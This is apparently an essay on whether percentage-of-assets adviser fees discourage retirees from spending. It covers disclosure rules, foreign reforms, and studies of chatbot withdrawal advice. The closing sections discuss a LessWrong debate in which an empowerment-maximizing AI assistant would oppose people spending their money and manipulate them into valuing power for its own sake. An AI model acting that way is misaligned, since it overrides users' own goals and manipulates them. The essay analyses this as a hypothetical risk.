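Annuities are a more relevant test than stocks, because buying one usually takes money out of the account and helps the retiree spend it. *Do Financial Professionals Recommend Annuities?* (Arapakis and Wettstein, 2023) reports a June 2023 survey of 400 American financial professionals. More than 90% were at least somewhat concerned that clients would use up their savings, and about three-quarters discussed with them the chance of living to an age such as 95.

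Even so, about two-thirds of the advisers had suggested an annuity to fewer than half of their retired clients, and more than two-fifths had suggested one with guaranteed lifetime income to fewer than a quarter of them. Only 12% recommended annuities to at least three-quarters of their retired clients, according to InvestmentNews.

Advisers who worry that clients will outlive their money but rarely mention annuities are doing what an asset-based fee rewards. But the Center for Retirement Research brief doesn't separate advisers' answers by how they are paid. If advisers on commission were just as reluctant to mention annuities, the fee could not be the reason. The brief also doesn't measure how many clients should have an annuity, and some will already have enough income from Social Security and a pension.

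Clients' reluctance is another explanation. Only about 40% of the professionals thought most clients buy an annuity after they suggest one, and an adviser may stop suggesting something that clients keep refusing. Lack of knowledge probably matters too. InvestmentNews' *Does low knowledge of annuities help explain low adoption among advisors?* reports that advisers who know less about annuities recommend them less and think clients have little interest in them. But an adviser who would lose $3,000 a year by recommending a $300,000 annuity has little reason to learn about annuities, so pay may partly explain the lack of knowledge.

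Newer annuities that let advisers keep charging a percentage fee could help separate these explanations. If lost fees were the main obstacle, advisers should recommend annuities more often once they can charge for them. Colin Day, an adviser InvestmentNews interviewed, changed course and now recommends annuities to about 10% of clients. He says the old problem was the bad reputation of commissions and steak-dinner sales events. The new contracts remove both the commission and the loss of fees, so his experience fits either explanation.

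Recommending an annuity may also help an adviser keep a client. InvestmentNews' *Majority of polled financial pros agree annuities make client relationships stickier* (2025) reports on a survey of 504 professionals by Nationwide, an insurer, in which nearly three in four of those who sell annuities said the products help them keep clients. For an adviser with a 1% fee, though, this benefit would have to be very large to offset the lost income. If the retiree with $1 million moves $300,000 into an annuity that pays the adviser nothing, the yearly fee falls from $10,000 to $7,000. Even if the annuity made her certain to stay, the adviser would break even over the next year only if she would otherwise have had a 30% chance of leaving.

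Annuity sellers were involved in some of these studies, as they were in the research on why retirees save. Jackson was a partner in Arapakis and Wettstein's brief and supported Aubry and Yin's study, and Nationwide also sells annuities. Their involvement matters less for the simple counts of how often advisers suggest an annuity than for the claim that advisers should suggest one more often.

### The withdrawal rates advisers recommend

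The usual advice about withdrawals gives little support to the idea that advisers push clients to spend slowly. The 65-year-old couples in Blanchett and Finke's study withdrew about 2%, which InvestmentNews' *Retirees are wired to not touch their nest eggs, research suggests* notes is less than planners typically advise. A couple who switched to the 4% rule would roughly double their withdrawals.

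An adviser can recommend withdrawing 4%, however, and say nothing when a thrifty client takes 2%. Michael Finke suspects this kind of omission, and a survey of recommended rates would not detect it. Researchers would need to know what the adviser does next, such as whether they ask at the annual review what the client would like to do with the money. An adviser might stay silent to protect the fee, out of respect for the client's choice, or because the subject never comes up in a meeting about investments.

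Advisers could cause only part of retirees' slow spending, because many retirees don't have one. Journal of Accountancy's *Most retirees worry about savings — but few use financial advisers* reports a 2026 survey by the asset manager Schroders in which 68% were not working with an adviser. Suppose these people withdrew 3.9%, the starting rate that Morningstar considers safe, and the average for all retirees were still only 2.1%, the rate for 65-year-old couples with at least $100,000. Retirees with advisers would then have to add to their savings every year.

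Advice is more common among people with money to invest. According to Cole and colleagues, more than half of American households with investable wealth use some form of financial advice as they retire. If exactly half did, and the other half withdrew 3.9% a year, the advised half would have to withdraw only 0.3% to bring the average down to 2.1%. An advised retiree with $1 million would then live on Social Security and $3,000 a year from her savings. Some retirees do live like this, but fees could account for the whole gap only if advisers persuaded nearly all their clients to do so.

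## Changing the fee, the disclosure or the default

If fees are only part of the reason retirees spend slowly, changing the fee can solve only part of the problem. Regulators have also required advisers to tell clients about their incentives, and lawmakers have changed what happens to savings when a retiree does nothing. Most of these reforms had other goals, such as ending sales commissions or collecting tax, so the evidence on them rarely covers retirees' spending.

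### What American advisers have to disclose

*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, observes that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. In the United States, the main disclosure for ordinary investors is the relationship summary, or Form CRS. Since 2020, SEC-registered advisers and broker-dealers have had to give one to each retail client. An adviser's summary can be at most two pages long, and the client must receive it by the time she signs the contract.

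The SEC's instructions, published in the Federal Register (2019), require advisers to summarize their main fees and the conflicts those fees create. For asset-based fees, advisers "could" include the instructions' sample statement that clients with more in their accounts pay more in fees, so the firm may have a reason to "encourage the retail investor to increase the assets" it manages.

This wording is accurate, but a retiree could read it and expect her adviser to ask for more deposits, without realizing that the same incentive applies when she wants to withdraw $50,000 for a trip. The form also lists questions for clients to ask, including how much of a $10,000 investment would go to fees, but none is about withdrawals.

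The timing doesn't help retirees either. Advisers must deliver the form again when they recommend a rollover or a new kind of account or service, but not when a client starts to live on her savings. A client who hired her adviser at 45 may have last read about the conflict 20 years before it began to matter to her spending.

The SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Form CRS Disclosures* (2021) reports that some firms described their fees but not the incentives those fees create, and that others said only that they "may" have a conflict of interest. Some firms explained that their fiduciary duty reduced the conflict. The SEC does not allow this explanation on the form because it distracts from the conflict.

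Rostad and Garcia (2021), in *The Case to Fix Form CRS Disclosure*, complain that 5 of 12 large fee-only advisers did not mention their fiduciary status. Those five may have been following SEC rules, which require advisers to describe their duty in set wording about the client's "best interest". Among the mistakes SEC staff found were advisers calling themselves fiduciaries in that description.

The 2019 instructions are still current, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Form CRS*. The law firm Orrick's *SEC Division of Examinations issues risk alert to investment advisers on conflicts* (2026) describes a June 2026 warning from SEC examiners about advisers who had not adequately disclosed conflicts or had misdescribed their pay in their longer brochures. The following month, the SEC proposed making electronic delivery the default for required disclosures, according to Williams's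 *How SEC's e-delivery rule could cut paperwork, costs for advisors* (2026). That would change how clients receive the form but not what they learn from it about withdrawals.

### How readers understood the draft

Before adopting the form, the SEC had the research organization RAND test a draft. InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers* (2018) reports that nearly 90% of the 1,816 people surveyed said the form would help them make informed decisions. But in RAND's 31 in-person interviews, people often could not apply what they had read. The Investment Adviser Association's *Comments on the Investor Advocate Report Regarding Investor Testing* points out that the survey asked for opinions and was not designed to measure comprehension.

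A smaller test gives a better idea of why readers might miss this conflict. Kleimann Communication Group's *Final Report on Testing of Proposed Customer Relationship Summary Disclosures* (2018) describes 90-minute interviews with 16 people as they read the draft. Nearly all understood that one kind of account charges for transactions and the other charges a percentage of assets. The draft also stated plainly that the firm had an incentive to increase the assets in the account, but when readers discussed conflicts of interest, they mostly talked about payments from other companies for recommending those companies' investments.

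Many readers also took their "best interest" to mean having more money in the account. One said, "I should ultimately end up with more money". To someone who thinks this way, an adviser with an incentive to increase her assets seems to share her goal. The disclosure could therefore reassure retirees who already judge their finances by whether the balance is rising, when it should warn them.

The readers understood that their interests could change with retirement or divorce, so a more specific statement might have worked better. They were also imagining that they had at least $10,000 to invest and no existing accounts, which is very different from deciding how much to withdraw at 70. In a second round of testing, AARP (2018), the advocacy group for older Americans that helped pay for the first round, found that readers were still confused after significant changes to the form. Both rounds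 used versions of the draft, which the SEC later shortened and reorganized around questions, so the results may not fully apply to the form clients receive now.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

A client who understands the conflict still has to decide how much to discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied this with jars of coins. One person guessed a jar's value after a brief look, with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was higher. The guessers did not discount these advisers' suggestions enough, even when they knew about the conflict, and disclosure could lead the advisers to exaggerate more.

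Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggests $24, and the guesser takes off $2 and says $22. If the adviser discloses the conflict, he might suggest $28, and the guesser might take off $4 and say $24. She discounts his advice more after the disclosure, but her guess is further from the true value.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers might do this. After a disclosure, advisers may feel that the client has had fair warning, and they may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect the client to discount their advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that found evidence for both. People in these experiments also discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. A retiree could make this comparison by paying a planner by the hour for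 a second opinion on her spending.

Competition may also restrain advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But reputation works best when clients find out that the advice was bad, and a retiree who dies with $1 million may never learn that she could have afforded to visit her sister every summer.

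In all these experiments, an adviser makes a recommendation. A client who knows about the fee can wonder whether 4% would be safe when her adviser recommends withdrawing 3% a year, but the client has no advice to discount if the adviser never raises the subject. Disclosure therefore helps least when advisers stay silent, which is what Michael Finke worries about.

### Replacing the percentage

Under a flat fee, an adviser doesn't lose income when a client spends. At the average annual retainer of $2,926 in ThinkAdvisor's survey, the retiree with $1 million would pay about $73,000 over 25 years, however much she spent. With a 1% fee, she would pay $140,000 if she spent all her savings and $250,000 if she spent only the return. The retainer may cover only planning, though, so she might have to manage her own investments or pay someone else to.

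The same flat fee is a poor deal for someone with little money. At 1%, a client with $100,000 pays $1,000 a year, so the flat fee would nearly triple her costs. It would be cheaper only if she had more than about $293,000. It would also take a growing share of her savings as she spent them. She could pay for advice by the hour instead, but if she is spending too fast without knowing it, she may not think to ask.

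Changing the fee also does not make a sincerely cautious adviser less cautious, and a client who hates to see her balance fall may ignore better advice.

Annuities that can be held inside a fee-paying account are a narrower fix. The adviser no longer loses income by recommending one, but still earns more when the contract's value stays high, and so has a reason to suggest that the client delay drawing income from it. The arrangement also favors contracts that have an account value, because an adviser usually can't charge a percentage fee on a simple annuity that pays an income from the first month and can't be cashed in.

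### British and Australian limits on pay

Britain has changed how advisers are paid more thoroughly than the United States has, though it has not banned percentage fees. From the end of 2012, its Retail Distribution Review stopped product companies from paying advisers commission on new retail investments. Advisers had to agree their charges with clients instead, and many chose to charge a percentage of the money invested, often with a further percentage each year. Advisers could no longer earn more commission by selling one company's fund over another's, but those who charged a yearly percentage still earned more when clients kept their money invested.

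It may also have left more people without advice. The Financial Advice Market Review, a 2016 report by the British Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that the share of retail investment products sold without advice had risen from about 40% in 2011–12 to around two-thirds in 2014–15. Some of these buyers may have preferred to save money by buying online. Others could now see the price of advice and were unwilling to pay it.

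A later British rule is more relevant to lifetime income. Members of a defined benefit pension can often exchange their lifetime income for a lump sum. Many advisers used to charge only if the client transferred, a practice called contingent charging. FCA data show that between April 2015 and September 2018, advisers recommended a transfer to 69% of the members they advised, although the FCA believed most people would be better off keeping the pension.

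Suppose the lump sum is £400,000 and the adviser charges 2% for a transfer and 0.5% a year afterward. The adviser earns £8,000 at once and about £2,000 a year if the client transfers, and nothing if the client keeps the pension. In October 2020 the FCA banned contingent charging for most of these transfers, with exceptions for people in serious ill health or financial hardship. Outside those exceptions, advisers now have to charge the same for advice to transfer as for advice to keep the pension.

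Even with the ban, the adviser earns the £2,000 a year only if the client transfers. The FCA tried to limit this second incentive by requiring advisers to consider moving the money into the client's workplace pension, where the adviser might earn no yearly fee. The ban's effect is hard to measure because rising interest rates sharply reduced the lump sums on offer from 2022, which would have made transfers less attractive anyway.

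Australia's Future of Financial Advice reforms, mandatory since July 2013, banned most commissions on investments but restricted asset-based fees only on borrowed money. If a client invests $300,000 of her own money and $200,000 of borrowed money, a 1% fee can apply only to the $300,000. The adviser earns no extra fee by persuading her to borrow more, but still loses $500 a year if she withdraws $50,000 of her own money to spend. Clients must also renew their consent to ongoing fees every year, which gives them a regular chance to ask what they are paying for.

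### Making people withdraw

Required minimum distributions apply whatever the adviser recommends. Congress designed them to collect tax on retirement accounts, and they now start at 73 for people born from 1951 to 1959 and at 75 for those born later. Before 2020 they started at 70½, so Congress has been letting people wait longer before they must withdraw.

The owner divides the previous year-end balance by a number based on life expectancy. At 73 the divisor is 26.5, so someone with $1 million must withdraw about $37,700, or 3.8%. The share rises to 5.0% at 80, 6.3% at 85 and 8.2% at 90.

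This schedule works fairly well as a guide to spending. With a 2% real return, someone who starts with $1 million at 73 would withdraw about $44,000 at 85 and $41,000 at 95, after inflation, and would still have around $370,000 left. She can't run out, because each withdrawal is a fraction of what remains, but a market crash would cut her income.

But she doesn't have to spend the money. If she lives on $20,000 of her $37,700 and puts what is left after tax in a brokerage account, an adviser who manages both accounts loses almost nothing. The asset-based fee therefore gives the adviser a reason to favor reinvesting the distribution, as it did for leaving the money in the original account.

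The best evidence that many people withdraw from retirement accounts only because they have to comes from 2009, when Congress suspended required minimum distributions for a year after the financial crisis. In *Do Required Minimum Distribution Rules Matter?* (2017), Brown, Poterba and Richardson found that about a third of the affected people with retirement accounts at TIAA stopped their withdrawals. The other two-thirds may have needed the money or never changed their instructions. Some of those who stopped may have been waiting for stock prices to recover from their recent collapse.

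That study measured withdrawals rather than spending. Bavafa and colleagues found that median balances in bank and brokerage accounts also fell over the 12 years they studied, which suggests that retirees don't move all the money they withdraw into other accounts. But those medians come from different groups of account holders, so they can't show how much of a typical distribution retirees spend.

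### Providing income by default

An employer can build lifetime income into the default investment, which workers get if they don't choose another. Once a worker turns 55, BlackRock's LifePath Paycheck, which launched in 2024, gradually sets aside up to about 30% of their savings to pay for a lifetime income. In September 2025 the US Department of Labor confirmed that a default investment can include a lifetime income guarantee.

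If the retiree with $1 million put 30% of it into an annuity paying 7% a year, she would receive $21,000 a year for life. If she spent 80% of that, as households in Blanchett and Finke's study did with their lifetime income, and still spent only the 2% return on her other $700,000, she would spend about $30,800 a year instead of $20,000. This is a rough estimate, since the 80% comes from people who already had pensions and may not apply to someone who acquires an annuity by default. Inflation would also erode the $21,000 unless the contract adjusted for it.

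Products like BlackRock's set money aside for an annuity by default, but usually let the worker decide at retirement whether to buy one, a step that many retirees resist. Making the purchase automatic would probably lead more people to get an annuity, but the purchase is hard to reverse, and a retiree in poor health or with urgent bills could lose a lot by not opting out in time.

Australia's Retirement Income Covenant, in force since July 2022, instead requires pension funds to have a strategy to help members balance three goals: a high expected income in retirement, protection against risks such as a long life or inflation, and flexible access to savings. This changes the stated aim from building up a balance to providing an income. The covenant doesn't require funds to offer any particular product or to place members in one automatically, and funds can still charge a percentage of members'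 savings.

In 2023 Australia's two financial regulators reviewed how funds were carrying out the covenant and criticized their lack of urgency. The government now plans to publish information on members' retirement outcomes from 2027, which could show whether a fund's members are getting more income. Australia also requires minimum withdrawals, which start earlier and at a higher rate than in the United States, at 5% a year from age 65 to 74. As in the United States, retirees can reinvest the money elsewhere.

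### The cautious retiree and the one who may run out

A reform that helps the retiree with $1 million could harm someone who is already spending too fast. For example, a second retiree, aged 65, has $150,000 and withdraws $15,000 a year. Her savings will last about 11 years at a 2% real return, before any fees.

| Reform | $1 million, spends $20,000 a year | $150,000, withdraws $15,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
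| Clear disclosure of the fee's incentive | May question advice to spend less, if she gets any | May wrongly dismiss sound advice to cut back |
| Flat fee of $2,926 instead of 1% | Saves about $7,000 a year; adviser loses nothing when she spends | Pays about $1,400 a year more, or goes without advice |
| Required minimum distributions | Must withdraw about $37,700 at 73, but can reinvest it | No effect, since she already withdraws more |
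| Default annuity with 30% of savings, paying 7% | Receives $21,000 a year, which she may spend more readily | Her other savings last about 10 years, but she keeps $3,150 a year for life |

Disclosure is the cheapest of these reforms and the easiest to adopt, but the adviser's income still depends on the balance, and clients have to work out what that means for them. Changing the fee is the most direct way to stop rewarding advisers for keeping money in the account. Its effect on spending depends on how much the reward influenced their advice, which nobody has measured. Defaults can help even people who have no adviser, and they address the reluctance to withdraw, which probably matters more than the adviser's incentive. Of the four, only the annuity gives the second retiree some protection against running out, though it leaves her with $45,000 less for an emergency.

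Advisers can also undo a default if the way they are paid doesn't change. Suppose the first retiree's workplace plan has set aside $300,000 for lifetime income, and an adviser recommends moving it into an account with a 1% fee. If she agrees, the adviser gains $3,000 a year. She must then receive a new copy of Form CRS, but the current instructions require only a general description of the conflict, not an explanation of what she would lose by giving up the income.

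## Advice from language models that charge no asset-based fee

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can help show whether an asset-based fee affects financial advice, because their makers don't collect a share of the user's savings. If their advice is also to hold on to money, the fee can't be the only source of that advice. The comparison is only partial, though, because language models are trained on text that includes financial advisers' writing.

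### From a written question to a simulated lifetime

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues recruited 1,000 American adults online and asked each to write three messages to a chatbot. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to invest. Removing unusable answers left 952 sets of messages, averaging 97 words each. Almost half of the writers had used AI for financial advice in the previous three months.

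The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each simulated year has five steps:

1. The simulation picks a set of messages at random from survey respondents of similar age, income and employment status.
2. It replaces figures in the messages, such as age, pay or savings, with those of the simulated person.
3. GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, answers in at most 200 words.
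4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment.
5. The simulated person follows the advice exactly, and the simulation draws their next wages, any job loss and their investment returns.

The next year starts from the new balance, but GPT-5.2 has no record of its earlier advice.

In one example, a 26-year-old takes home $62,223 a year and has $24,380 saved. The messages come from a respondent who wants to go out more but will "struggle to justify spending". GPT-5.2 answered that this person could safely spend more and suggested a separate account for fun. It also recommended an emergency fund and investing 15% to 25% of gross pay. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, which is 29% of take-home pay. So when a thrifty person asks for help with spending, a chatbot can encourage them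 to spend more and still recommend saving a lot.

### Large savings, small withdrawals

People who followed the language models' advice had over $1 million by the time they retired. Those still working at 60 to 64 had an average of $2.1 million and were still saving 7% of their take-home pay. The researchers' life-cycle model calculates the best choices for people with the same luck in jobs and markets. In that model, people of the same age had an average of $1.3 million and were already drawing on their savings, spending about $99,000 a year on pay of $60,000.

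More surprisingly, simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice built up an emergency fund but made little use of it when they lost their jobs. Their income fell by about half, and the spending GPT-5.2 recommended fell by a similar percentage, even though they had plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, people used their reserves, so their spending barely fell. GPT-5.2 brought up emergency funds or other ready cash in 84% of its answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned them.

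The language models advised retirees to spend only slightly more than their income. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, while almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdrew less than 4%.

Two features of the method could exaggerate this caution. The messages included a person's savings only if the original writer had mentioned them, so GPT-5.2 often had to answer without that figure. And if an answer named no amount to spend or save, GPT-5 Mini set spending equal to income, which counted as advice to withdraw nothing. Choukhmane and colleagues checked both by giving GPT-5.2 all the figures and asking it directly for dollar amounts. The share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell only to 92.4%, and the cut in spending after a job loss was nearly the same.

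A remaining weakness is that almost none of the people surveyed were over 80. All simulated retirees, from 65 to 89, share the messages of the same 132 retired respondents, so a simulated 88-year-old may ask about the concerns of someone 20 years younger.

### Four percent at every age

Other chatbots give similar advice. In a study for the Journal of Financial Planning, Swarn Chatterjee and two other finance professors asked seven of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, how much a 67-year-old retiree should withdraw. The retiree had a retired spouse, no dependents, no mortgage, and Medicare with supplementary insurance. The researchers used the free versions available in August 2025 and varied only the retiree's race and gender. According to a University of Georgia news article, *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), all seven chatbots recommended 4% in every case,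 but Quartz (2026) reports that two of them suggested 5% for some profiles.

Either answer is reasonable at 67. Someone that age who plans to live to 95 and earns 2% after inflation could withdraw about 4.7%. Asking about an 85-year-old would have been more revealing, because the same assumptions would allow about 11%.

The simulation does cover these ages, and the advice there differs from the 4% rule it resembles. The rule bases every withdrawal on the retiree's starting savings, but in the simulation a recommendation to withdraw 4% applies to whatever she has left that year, so her withdrawals shrink along with her savings and the money never runs out.

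For the retiree with $1 million, a 2% real return and 25 years to live, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | First year's spending | Total over 25 years | Left at death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend only the return | $20,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 4% of the current balance | $40,000 | $793,000 | $603,000 |
| 4% rule | $40,000 | $1,000,000 | $359,000 |
| Life-cycle model, known lifespan | $51,200 | $1,280,000 | $0 |

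Many of the simulated retirees would leave even more, because they earn more than 2%. Those nearing retirement held about 59% of their savings in stocks. At the simulation's average returns and tax rates, that mix grows by roughly 4.6% a year, so someone who kept it and withdrew 4% a year would, on average, never draw down her savings.

Still, the advice would double first-year spending for a retiree who now lives on $20,000. So a chatbot can recommend slower drawdown than the life-cycle model implies and still help the most reluctant spenders spend more.

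The simulation assumes that people would follow the advice. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, found that when investors on an American wealth platform began using an AI assistant, their investment in index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. So some people do act on a chatbot's investment advice, but the finding doesn't cover withdrawals in retirement.

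### A discount factor above one

Choukhmane and colleagues also worked out how patient someone would have to be to choose what the chatbot recommends. They measure patience with the discount factor (β in De Nardi and colleagues' equation), the weight a person puts on next year's satisfaction compared with this year's. It is normally a little below 1, since most people would rather enjoy something now than later.

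The researchers solved the life-cycle model for thousands of combinations of β and risk aversion, γ, and chose the pair that minimized

error(β, γ) = Σ (figure from the life-cycle model − figure from the advice)²

The sum covers 324 figures. They are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of savings relative to income at each age from 23 to 64, and of the share in stocks at each age from 23 to 88.

The last column of this table shows β to the 30th power, which is the weight on satisfaction 30 years from now if this year's weight is 1.

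| Messages | Language model | β | Weight 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents' | GPT-5.2 | 1.034 | 2.7 |
| Structured, written by the researchers | GPT-5.2 | 0.990 | 0.74 |
| Survey respondents' | Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 1.054 | 4.8 |
| Survey respondents' | GPT-5.6 Terra (a newer OpenAI model) | 1.032 | 2.6 |

A 35-year-old with a β of 1.034 would value a vacation at 65 nearly three times as much as the same vacation now, before allowing for the chance of dying first. Hardly anyone is this patient. The estimates of risk aversion, between 4.7 and 5.3, are within the usual range, so the life-cycle model can match the advice only by assuming extreme patience.

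Advice to save a fixed share of every paycheck can produce the same savings, and therefore the same β, without comparing the value of spending now and later, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 prefers to delay spending.

β also doesn't measure how slowly the advice draws down savings in retirement. The researchers left savings after 65 out of the calculation because a life-cycle model with only two adjustable preferences isn't designed to reproduce fixed withdrawal rules. But they did use the fitted values when they compared withdrawals. Even people with a β of 1.034 almost never withdrew less than 4%, so the withdrawal advice is more cautious than the extreme patience implied by the saving advice.

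### Why the advice is so cautious

Chatbots may advise slower withdrawals than the life-cycle model because they allow for bequests and the model does not. This is the simplest explanation, but Choukhmane and colleagues note that respondents rarely mentioned leaving money to anyone. The model also omits medical bills, which explain much of retirees' saving, so some of the difference may arise because its withdrawals are too fast. Neither omission readily explains why chatbots would advise a 40-year-old with ample savings to halve their spending after losing a job.

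The structured message gives some evidence on bequests because it includes a statement that the client has no bequest motive and doesn't care about wealth after death. With this message, GPT-5.2 recommended faster drawdown, withdrawals were less concentrated at or below 4%, and β fell to 0.990. But the message also includes a request for advice in the client's best interest, a reference to life-cycle planning, and expected returns. Adding only the sentence about bequests to the survey respondents' messages would show how much that assumption matters.

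The wording of the request changed the advice considerably. Few retirees would write such a message. As Choukhmane told MIT Sloan, "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is".

Another possibility is deliberate caution. People tend to save less than they are told to, so an adviser who wants a client to save 15% may recommend 20%. Choukhmane and colleagues call this a form of paternalism. It makes sense for workers, but if a retiree withdraws 2% when told to withdraw 4%, an adviser using the same reasoning would recommend more than 4%. Caution could still help retirees who overspend, but GPT-5.2 recommended low withdrawals to nearly everyone.

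The best explanation is that language models repeat rules of thumb from human writing about money. In the simulation, 31% of recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 34% of amounts were multiples of $5,000. In Blumberg (2026), *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, co-author Tim de Silva says the bias toward saving is "maybe not surprising", because many of the texts that models learn from describe how most people save too little. That warning is often fair for a 30-year-old but usually wrong for a well-off 80-year-old.

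Language models may pick up other human habits in the same way. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, collected portfolio recommendations from 32 models for 64 investor profiles. Some of their results suggest that the models had inherited home bias, the tendency of investors to favor their own country's companies. But nobody has yet traced the withdrawal advice to particular texts, and training that rewards cautious answers could produce similar advice.

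### Whether accumulation bias needs a fee

If chatbots learned their advice from human writing, they are not fully independent of the advice industry. Advisers who charge asset-based fees write many articles about retirement, and their firms may prefer rules that keep money invested. A chatbot could repeat advice that these fees helped make popular, much as a sincere adviser might keep giving it after switching to a flat fee. But the 4% rule came from a study of historical returns, and journalists, government agencies and annuity sellers also write about retirement. Asset-based fees could have a large or negligible influence on this writing.

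The simulation shows that an adviser can recommend holding on to savings without having a financial stake in the balance. The job-loss results are the clearest sign of accumulation bias, because the people who had lost their jobs had built up reserves for that purpose. The retirement results are more open to dispute because of what the benchmark leaves out.

The results don't rule out that charging a percentage makes human advisers more cautious. Advisers and chatbots both commonly recommend withdrawing about 4%, which suggests that the fee has little effect on the rate advisers quote. But these studies can't show whether the fee keeps advisers silent, as Michael Finke suspects, because they tested only chatbots' answers to people who had asked for advice.

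AI companies could also come to have a financial interest in what their chatbots recommend. GPT-5.2 mentioned Vanguard products in 7% of its answers, although fewer than 3% of respondents had named any specific fund or stock. De Silva thinks the recommendations are reasonable but warns in Blumberg's article that AI companies may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products. Quartz notes that users can now connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. If a company received a yearly fee on money that users kept in a fund, it would lose income whenever they withdrew money to spend, and its chatbot would no longer be a useful comparison with asset-based advice.

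To study the fee more directly, researchers could send the retired respondents' messages to human advisers who charge in different ways and compare their recommended withdrawals with the chatbots'. They could also randomly tell a language model either that it works for a firm that charges 1% of assets or that it works for one that charges a flat fee. Because the model and the client's message would be identical, any consistent difference in the advice would come from the stated fee. A language model may not respond to a described fee as a person responds to a real one, but the experiment would at least separate the fee's effect from that of the kind of client who chooses to pay it.

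## How far the comparison carries to AI assistants that maximize human options

The chatbots in those simulations earned nothing when a user's savings grew. But a developer who trains an assistant to keep the user's options open could give it a score that rises with the user's savings, even if no one pays a fee. Any reason to discourage a withdrawal would then come from the training objective. How closely the assistant would resemble an adviser with an asset-based fee depends on how the developer measures options.

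### Options in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the best-known measure of options, empowerment, in 2005. They wanted a motive that could apply to any animal or machine, and money in a bank account was one of their examples. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea as preparedness, noting that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

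Formally, empowerment is a channel capacity, the most information that a person's actions can carry into a later situation:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here s is her current situation, A is her action or series of actions, and S′ is the situation some steps later. H(S′) is the uncertainty, in bits, about that later situation for someone who doesn't know what she will do. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they know. The difference, I, measures how much her actions determine the later situation. The maximum is taken over every possible pattern of behavior, p(a), including patterns she would never follow.

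If each action has only one possible result, H(S′ | A) is zero, and H(S′) is largest when all the situations she can reach are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of those situations.

Suppose a woman has 8 units of money and can spend any whole number of them this month. She can end the month with any of nine balances, from 0 to 8, so her empowerment is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If she spends 4 units on a meal, she can reach only five balances, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Her enjoyment of the meal adds nothing, because empowerment measures only what she can still do. If she never spends anything, her empowerment stays at 3.17 bits for the rest of her life.

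### The debate on LessWrong

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, proposed that a powerful AI system should maximize people's empowerment instead of its own. The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Human values are complicated and likely to change, so an AI system trying to learn them in detail could get them badly wrong. But nearly any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more health, knowledge and money. Cannell argued that the more weight people put on the distant future, the more closely the plan that maximizes their power matches the plan that best serves their values.

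Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that an AI assistant that maximizes human options would ignore what people wanted their power for and oppose their using it. Steiner argued that it would do best by persuading people to want power for its own sake, so everyone would end up with the same goal, whatever they had wanted at the start. Steven Byrnes agreed that the system would favor people accumulating resources over spending them, and added that it would also favor their wanting to do so.

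Another commenter, Zhao, focused on how far ahead the system looks. It will neglect the future if it looks only a short way ahead, but it will never let people spend their money if it looks too far. Any fixed cutoff would also cause odd behavior near that date.

Cannell conceded part of this, writing that "long-termism favors saving/investing over spending", and said the title includes "almost" because empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want. Cannell offered three remedies: adjusting how much the system discounts the future, adding learned human values for the short term, and recognizing that much spending converts one kind of power into another.

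### Discounting the future

An assistant that discounts the future would maximize a sum such as

score = E₁ + βE₂ + β²E₃ + …

where E₁ is the woman's empowerment next year, E₂ is her empowerment the year after, and β is a number between 0 and 1. With a β of 0.5, keeping all 8 units for three years scores 5.55 bits, while buying the meal first scores 4.06. With a β of 0.1, so that the assistant barely looks past next year, the scores are 3.52 and 2.58.

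No discount rate will make the assistant favor the meal. Buying it reduces the person's power by 0.85 bits at every later date, so it lowers the weighted sum unless the assistant ignores the future entirely, in which case the assistant would be indifferent. Discounting can change the advice only when a choice gives the person more power at one time and less at another. For example, a retiree who exchanges her pension for a lump sum has more options this year and perhaps fewer at 90. With a high discount rate, the assistant would favor the lump sum, but it would then advise her not to spend it.

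Cannell's argument about long-term plans has a related problem. Plans for very different goals may well look alike at first, since a person who wants to travel and a person who wants to endow a library should both begin by saving. But the plans differ once it is time to spend the money, and an 80-year-old has usually reached that point.

Cannell also answered Byrnes's worry about the system changing what people want by arguing that a system more capable than any human could make people richer directly more easily than it could turn them into better savers. That may be true, but an assistant that manages a retiree's index funds has little influence over the funds' returns. Like a human adviser, it has more influence over her withdrawals.

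### Dinner with friends and dinner alone

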